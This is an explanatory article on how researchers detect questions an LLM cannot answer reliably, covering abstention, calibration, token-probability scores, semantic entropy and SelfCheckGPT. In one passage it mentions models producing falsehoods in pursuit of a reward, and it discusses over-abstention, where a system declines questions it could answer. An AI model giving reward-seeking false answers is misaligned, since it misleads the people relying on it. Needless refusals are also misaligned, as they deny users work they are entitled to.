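# Detecting questions beyond a large language model's knowledge

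## What it means for a question to lie beyond a model's knowledge

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models answer many questions correctly, but they also produce fluent answers that they have no basis for, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Detecting questions beyond a model's knowledge means finding a signal that separates the questions it can answer from the rest, so that the system can abstain. A system abstains when it responds with "I don't know", expresses doubt or points out what is wrong with the question instead of giving a definite answer.

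The stakes can be practical. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The owner doesn't state the dog's weight, so any single dose is a guess.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes hidden states, long vectors of numbers that represent what it has read, and from the last of these it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

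p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they give about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most probable token every time, but at ordinary settings it can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

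The procedure a language model uses to generate text does not check whether the answer is true. The model generates "I don't know" the same way as any other answer, so it writes those words only if training has made them likely in that context.

### Three cases

A model "knows" an answer, in the sense used here, if it reliably produces the right one. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is an answerable question whose answer appears many times in the training text, and any current model gets it right. The only mistake a cautious system could make is to decline to answer it.

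A question can have an answer that a particular model doesn't know, such as the birthday of a little-known researcher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the first author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Kalai himself could answer this, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

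Finally, some questions have a false premise, such as "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" Mark Twain wrote that novel, so no date is correct and nobody should answer the question as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues report that OLMo 7B Instruct, a small open model, answered that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939, and that it came out in June 1938.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, draw the distinction that separates the birthday and Orwell cases. Some tests require a system to notice when a passage contains no answer for any person or machine to find. Selective prediction, the subject of their paper, requires a model to abstain when its own answer would be wrong. A researcher building a detector can label the Orwell question as unanswerable once for all models, but has to run each model and check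 its answers to find out which answerable questions it gets wrong. Better training or a web search could enable a model to answer the birthday question, but the Orwell question would still have no answer because Orwell didn't write *Tom Sawyer*.

The line between questions a model answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly is also blurred, because the model samples its answers and may have only some probability of being right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

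A model may also decline because the answer would be harmful, a reason the three cases leave out. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, places this reason under human values, which it separates from the answerability of the query and the model's confidence in its response. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon, for example, doesn't show whether the model knows how. The survey's three reasons may also be partly distinct inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports internal directions for them that overlap only in part, though it studied just two small models.

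### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. All three birthdays are hallucinations, and so is Orwell's imaginary publication date. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the word covers errors with different causes, and they single out confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, so asking again tends to give a different one. The birthday answers fit this description well.

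A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will instead repeat the same false answer on every attempt, perhaps assigning it high probability. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such consistent errors from confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. A method that looks for instability might therefore work on the birthday example but is very unlikely to detect the misconception.

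Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's date of birth cannot work it out from anything else, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate for such arbitrary facts in models that have only been through the first stage of training, on raw text. The rate should be at least about the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The bound applies only to facts without a pattern, but models also fail on questions that contain everything needed to answer them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

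### Six kinds of question that call for abstention

A false premise is only one of the problems a question can have. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six kinds. The examples below come from their datasets, and some are slightly reworded.

| Kind | What stands in the way of a definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
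| False premise | The question takes something untrue for granted | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | What audience score does the latest season of *The Rings of Power* have on Rotten Tomatoes? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
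| Underspecified context | The background supplied lacks a key fact | A counselor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to major in STEM? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

Kirichenko and colleagues say that these kinds are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Stale questions fit the three cases least well. The question about the Rotten Tomatoes score has a definite answer that anyone with a web browser can look up, but it is unanswerable for a model whose information stops at a certain date. That makes it similar to the birthday question. However, a model can often detect from the wording alone ("latest", "current") that its information may be out of date, while nothing in the wording of the birthday question shows that the model lacks the answer.

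A good response also depends on the kind of question. For the Olympics question, it is enough to say that the organisers have not yet chosen a host. The model should ask the basketball fan which team "we" means, and correct the person asking about Orwell. These responses all count as abstention because none gives the definite answer requested. But one signal probably won't detect all these kinds of question equally well, since a model may be quite certain about Twain and still accept the premise about Orwell.

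### Measuring detection

Most detection methods produce a number for each answer, such as a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, and 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a method gives doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three right ones. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

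A score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A model that reports 70% confidence on everything, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. On average, it gave 91% probability to whichever digit it picked, which is far too high for images containing no digit. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the same score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

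Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 of those right has a coverage of 60% and an accuracy of 80% on what it answers. The two figures need to be read together, because a system can usually raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. Kamath and colleagues tested a question-answering model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material and required 80% accuracy on the questions it answered. The model could answer 48% of the questions when they were selected by the probability it gave its top answer. Selecting them with a separate classifier, trained to predict the model's mistakes, raised coverage to 56%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed about 75%.

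The gap between 56% and 75% consists largely of over-abstention, or declining to answer questions the model would have answered correctly. In the example with 100 questions, if the model would have answered 15 of the 40 declined questions correctly, those 15 are over-abstentions. A system that says "I don't know" to every question is useless, even though it never states a falsehood.

Strictly, measuring over-abstention requires knowing what the model would have said if it had answered. Kirichenko and colleagues instead use a fixed label on each question for whether abstention is appropriate, and compute precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions where it is. Precision falls when a model declines to name the capital of France. It would also fall when a model declined the birthday question, even if the model could only have given a wrong date.

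### From rejecting a character to declining a question

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is older than language models. Chow (1957) studied automatic character recognition and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Under what is now called Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if its most probable class is probable enough. If the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, then answering with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a case that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses, the classifier needs a probability above 0.8. Later work distinguished reasons for rejecting. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) use "ambiguity rejection"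 for cases where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, for instance because two classes overlap, and "novelty rejection" for cases where the input is too unlike the training data. Research on novelty grew into out-of-distribution detection, a term that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel. But Kamath and colleagues point out that declining every unfamiliar question would be too conservative, because models often answer such questions correctly.

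Free-form answers make the problem harder. A digit classifier's top probability is the probability of one of ten answers, but a language model spreads its probability over strings of text, many of which mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Suppose a model gives these replies probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, applied to the most probable string, would reject the answer, even though the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning.

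A language model also has no fixed list of classes to compare. A birthday has at most 366 possible answers, but there is no such limit on dissertation titles. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. Chow's machine could signal a rejection unmistakably, whereas a language model abstains in prose. Wen and colleagues note that it may abstain only partially, saying that it cannot answer and then offering a guess.

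## Confidence read from token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so a detector can calculate a confidence score from a single answer with almost no extra computation. However, the model computes how likely "Paris" is as the next token, while the detector needs the probability that the answer is true.

### From tokens to a score for the answer

Suppose an answer has T tokens, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the token at position t, given the question and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product

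P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T.

Programs usually add logarithms instead, log P = Σ_t log p_t, because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

The product also shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.12, although the model was equally sure of every token in both. The usual correction, length normalization, takes the geometric mean:

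P_norm = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σ_t log p_t).

This gives 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity, another common score, is 1/P_norm, so it ranks answers in exactly the reverse order.

Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens contains a date, and the model gives the date token a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99. P_norm is still 0.88. Some detectors use the arithmetic mean, which is 0.95 here. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a single improbable token moves this mean less than it moves a product. The lowest token probability, min_t p_t, is 0.1, so it flags the date.

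These scores use only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Entropy takes account of the alternatives as well:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, but if ten rivals share it equally, the entropy is 1.84. A detector can take the mean entropy over the answer or the maximum. *TRACE* (2026) lists several other options, including the entropy of only the first few tokens and the slope of entropy along the answer.

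### Why a correct answer can score low

In this example, the probabilities are invented and each word counts as one token. A model asked who wrote *Frankenstein* could begin its answer with "Mary" (0.4), "Frankenstein" (0.3), "The" (0.2) or "It" (0.1). It samples "The" and writes "The (0.2) novel (0.5) was (0.6) written (0.7) by (1) Mary (0.98) Shelley (1)", where each number is the probability of the word before it. Asked for the capital of Australia, the same model assigns 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.4 to "Canberra", and answers "Sydney".

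| Score | "The novel was written by Mary Shelley" (right) | "Sydney" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Entropy at the first token | 1.28 | 0.67 |

The wrong answer looks more reliable on three of the four scores, and the length-normalized score favors the correct answer only slightly. But the low-probability words in the correct answer could all be replaced without changing which author it names. If answers that begin differently name Mary Shelley just as reliably, her total probability is about 0.98.

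Ambiguity lowers the scores too. A model asked when "we" last missed the NCAA tournament may spread its probability over several years because the question doesn't identify the team, even if the model could give the right year for any team named. A low score may also come from a long answer, unless the detector normalizes for length. A token-probability score therefore depends on the model's knowledge of the fact, its choice of wording, the ambiguity of the question and the length of the answer, and the score alone doesn't show which of these made it low.

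High scores can also mislead, since a model may give high probability to a misconception it has learned. For this reason, *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses log-probabilities as inputs to a separate estimate of success rather than as probabilities of success. Token-probability scores are also poor at detecting unanswerable questions.

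Researchers can reduce the effect of wording by restricting the form of the answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for example, tells its models to reply in one short sentence with no introduction or explanation. Multiple-choice questions restrict the answer further, to a single letter.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Companies first pretrain a chatbot's base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. Post-training often damages calibration, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Before post-training, the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were correct on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The match was much worse afterward.

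Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. They measured the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, they sorted the probabilities of all four options into ten bins of equal width, compared the average probability in each bin with the share of those options that were correct, and averaged the gaps:

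ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here |B_m| is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, acc is the share of the bin's cases that are correct, and conf is their average probability. A score of zero is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran each post-trained model twice, with the plain prompt they gave the base model and in the chat format that users normally see. Model sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

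| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
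| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Post-training added 0.13 to the expected calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. The increase varied a lot between models, and in each family it was smaller for the larger model. The comparison requires access to both the base and post-trained versions of a model, so it doesn't include the flagship commercial models of 2026.

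Multiple-choice results might not carry over to questions with free-form answers. To test this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped them by meaning (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

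Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training objective. Pretraining penalises a model more when it gives the actual text a lower probability. A model that puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering that probability, so pretraining should correct the mismatch as long as the correction is easy to learn. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but they partly assume that pretraining finds these improvements. Training on preferences or rewards has a different objective, which does not guarantee calibration.

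Three versions of Mistral 7B fit this account. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, with the same kind of objective as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. So the type of post-training seems to matter, although this comparison covers only one family of models. Base models were underconfident in mathematics, however, when they wrote out their working first. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a small share of the 50 samples.

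One remedy is to score the post-trained model's answer with the base model's probabilities, which only works if the base model is available. *Probability is Not Enough* uses one such method, BaseCal, for comparison.

Poor calibration is less of a problem if right answers still score higher than wrong ones, because a developer can then choose a threshold from labelled examples. But the ranking is often weak too. On one question set in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the AUROC for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was 0.63 with perplexity, 0.62 with the probability of the whole answer and 0.58 with mean token entropy. Perplexity had the highest AUROC of the three even though its calibration error was by far the largest.

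### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues introduced the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (May 2026) to get more information from a single answer. They argue that averaging entropy over an answer's tokens discards useful information about how it varies from token to token.

The method first builds a reference distribution. The model answers a set of questions, and a person or another model marks each answer right or wrong. CES pools the entropies of all the tokens in the right answers and defines F(z) as the share of them that are at or below z. For a new answer, it computes the entropy at each token, takes the mean and the maximum, looks both up in the reference distribution and combines them:

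CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

The score combines the mean and maximum entropy of the answer's tokens, and a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. If the mean exceeds 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum exceeds 95%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.87. Including the maximum helps catch a single uncertain token that the mean would dilute. The detector needs only one generated answer and doesn't use the model's hidden states. A second version doesn't require marking the reference answers as right or wrong. It builds the reference distribution F from all of them, assuming that most are right.

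CES still measures uncertainty about tokens. In the *Frankenstein* example, the maximum would reflect the many possible openings just as it would reflect doubt about the author.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models, including small Llama models and GPT-4.1, on eight datasets of trivia, biomedical questions, reading comprehension and arithmetic. This gave 80 combinations of model and dataset, mostly with 500 answers each. In 72 of them, the entropies for right and wrong answers differed by a statistically significant amount, but the differences were small. In the median case, the cumulative distributions of entropy for right and wrong answers were never more than 10 percentage points apart.

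The median AUROC for CES was 0.653, so a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one about 65% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for a Llama 2 model on real search queries to 0.79 for a Llama 3 model on arithmetic. Perplexity and mean entropy, which need no reference distribution, both had a median of 0.652. Counting the tokens in the answer gave 0.562.

Villani and colleagues claim that CES is statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample many answers (ten per question in their experiments), including semantic entropy. They ranked 17 methods on each of the 80 combinations. CES had an average rank of 6.29, and the best method had 6.16. Their statistical test treats two methods as different only if their average ranks are at least 2.78 apart, so the claim holds by that test.

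But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The sampling methods also did poorly here, with median AUROCs between 0.647 and 0.651 for three versions of one leading method and 0.665 for another. Perplexity was only 0.001 behind CES, so the tie is probably due more to these low scores than to the reference distribution.

The average also hides large differences on particular models. With GPT-4o-mini, asking the model whether its own answer was true beat CES on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.70 on biomedical questions. The same approach was often close to chance with the small Llama models, so it isn't a reliable replacement for CES.

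Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to measure performance. This probably inflates the AUROC only slightly, particularly for the version without marked answers, but it doesn't show how well a reference distribution from one set of questions works on another. They also acknowledge that CES is weaker on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which is a serious limitation for factual questions, where the best answer may be a name or a date. No test based on entropy can separate false answers from true ones if a model writes both with the same entropies.

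### When the provider hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read the full probability distribution at every token. Commercial providers may return probabilities for only the most probable tokens, or for none. *Certain but not Probable?* (November 2025) named OpenAI and DeepSeek as companies whose APIs return log-probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to its log-probability, so a user can compute P, P_norm and the lowest token probability exactly as with an open model.

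Entropy has to be approximated because the provider omits the probabilities of most tokens in the vocabulary. *Certain but not Probable?* groups the missing tokens into one "other" token, which slightly underestimates the entropy. For example, if the provider returns tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, treating the remaining 0.1 as one token gives an entropy of 1.17. If ten tokens share that 0.1 equally, the true entropy is 1.40. *EAGer* (2025) instead drops the missing tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and describes the result as a strong approximation.

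A short list of tokens may be enough in practice. Villani and colleagues got only the top 20 tokens from their four OpenAI models, yet the median AUROC for CES was 0.669 on those models and 0.642 on the six open ones. The models differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing tokens, but CES still did better than chance without them.

If the provider returns only text, a detector can use a surrogate, a second model whose probabilities are visible. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes DisAAD, a method that predicts the uncertainty of the provider's model from a surrogate's scores. But the two models may have learned different facts, so the surrogate may assign a low probability to an obscure birthday that the provider's model has learned. A user can also ask the provider's model the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask it how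 confident it is, since both methods need only the text of its replies.

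## Comparing repeated answers: sampling consistency and semantic entropy

If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time it is asked, whereas made-up answers tend to vary. A detector can therefore sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the agreement is 0.7. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, so the agreement was 1/3, the lowest possible with three samples.

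A small number of samples can easily mislead. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it in all of five samples about 33% of the time, and in all of ten about 11% of the time. Lowering the temperature also makes the answers agree more often without adding to the model's knowledge, so a threshold chosen at one temperature may not work at another.

Counting matching answers is easy when each answer is a letter or a number. It's harder with sentences, which can express one fact in many ways, and with paragraphs, which may agree on some facts and differ on others.

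### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the idea to whole passages in *SelfCheckGPT*. Their method samples extra answers to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original answer by how well the extra answers support it. They compared five ways of judging support. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, scoring yes as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, so 15 noes and 5 yeses give 0.75.

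A version that needs less computation uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. The version that needs the least computation only counts words. It finds the word in the sentence that appears least often across the samples, on the assumption that a name or date missing from the other answers is probably invented.

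Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in about 73% of them. For each passage they drew 20 extra samples at a temperature of 1. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged sentences are false as the detector flags more sentences. Random scoring would get about 0.73, the share of false sentences, so a result of 0.9 here is less impressive than it looks. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's score for a whole passage and the human score.

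| Method | Finding false sentences (chance 0.73) | Finding true sentences (chance 0.27) | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average token log-probability from a surrogate, LLaMA 30B | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Samples, rarest word | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Samples, NLI model | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
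| Samples, asking a language model | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The best sampling methods did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. Token probabilities from a surrogate model were barely better than chance at finding false sentences, so a user who sees only text would have done much better by sampling GPT-3 again.

Asking a language model about every sentence takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so 20 samples require about 160 comparisons per passage. Four samples gave nearly the same correlation as 20 (0.76 against 0.78). Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so agreement between samples was a good but incomplete substitute for a reference text. All these results come from a single model that is now several generations old.

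### How semantic entropy works

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentences of one answer. Semantic entropy instead gives a score to the question, based on how widely the model's answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question and record their token probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
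3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If P(s) is the length-normalized probability of a sampled answer s, the probability of a group c is

P(c) = Σ_{s in c} P(s) / Σ_{all sampled s} P(s),

and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c).

The question matters in the second step because "Paris" on its own is not a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiments. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

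In the earlier example, three wordings of "Paris" had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If "Lyon" has the remaining 0.1, the entropy of the four strings is 1.28. After grouping, Paris has 0.9 and Lyon has 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 because differences in wording no longer count.

When a provider hides the probabilities, a discrete version replaces P(c) with the share of samples in the group. If n_c of N answers fall in group c,

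SE_discrete = −Σ_c (n_c / N) ln(n_c / N).

For the ten answers about Australia, split 7, 2 and 1, this gives

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers that all have the same meaning give 0 nats, and ten that all have different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version of semantic entropy worked about as well as the full version.

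### The 2024 *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in *Nature* on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They tested all 30 combinations of model and dataset, with 400 questions from each dataset. They left out any passages supplied with the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they also generated one answer at a low temperature, had GPT-4 mark it right or wrong, and checked whether semantic entropy predicted the mark.

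Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, had an average of 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states had 0.687. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

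The AUROC counts every kind of mistake, including consistent errors that the method isn't designed to catch. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the trained classifier could learn to catch those errors too, but it still did worse. They conclude that confabulations make up a large part of the models' mistakes. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have learned poorly from only 400 training examples per dataset.

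Longer texts need extra steps. A regenerated sentence from a biography may be about the person's family instead of their job, which doesn't show whether the model knew the job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split each biography into separate claims and to write six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then gave three new short answers to each question, for a total of 18 per claim. The score for a claim is the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, averaged over the six questions.

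Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest. The test is small. Farquhar and colleagues say that poorly targeted questions caused most of the method's errors.

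GPT-4 also sometimes declined to answer. Several replies of "unknown" have the same meaning, so the formula would give them low entropy and classify the claim as reliable. Farquhar and colleagues added a rule that sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". Any system based on agreement needs a rule like this, especially if the model often abstains.

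### Errors in grouping

The method depends on deciding correctly which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where this fails. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation. If ten answers split evenly between the two forms, the entropy is 0.69 nats, almost as high as for the 7–2–1 split between three cities, even though the answers don't contradict each other.

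The opposite mistake also occurs. In a blog post about the study, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although answering the question correctly requires distinguishing them.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but the groups can then depend on the order of the answers. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one group, but if the two full dates come first, they form separate groups.

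Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise this dependence on order. Their method scores the similarity of every pair of answers and lets each answer belong partly to several groups. They also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy,

H_α = ln(Σ_i p_i^α) / (1 − α),

which they apply to the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the groups. The setting α controls how much the most common meanings count. For simple shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the value approaches 0.80 as α approaches 1 and falls to 0.62 at α = 2, because the two minority answers then count for less. Li and Du report more stable estimates when there are few samples or the similarity judgments are noisy. However, a user of their method also has to choose α, the number of groups and how sharply to divide the answers among them.

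### Reducing the cost

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once, and say that about five samples are usually enough. Comparing the answers adds to the computation needed to generate them. With ten answers, the program makes nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing, one for each answer after the first, and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison may require checking entailment in both directions. Questions with the most varied answers therefore take the most computation to check.

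Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples with Bayesian estimation. The discrete formula takes the observed shares at face value, so a single sample always gives an entropy of 0. The Bayesian method assumes from the start that the model may have other answers that haven't appeared yet, and each new sample updates this assumption. In its basic form, with K possible meanings, the expected entropy is

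E[H] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ_j (a_j / A) ψ(a_j + 1),

where a_j is the number of samples with meaning j plus a constant α (unrelated to the α in Rényi entropy), A is the sum of all the a_j, and ψ is a standard mathematical function called the digamma function. Suppose there are two possible meanings and α is 1. One sample gives an expected entropy of 0.50, and ten identical samples give 0.25. The estimate falls as agreement builds up, whereas the discrete formula gives 0 in both cases.

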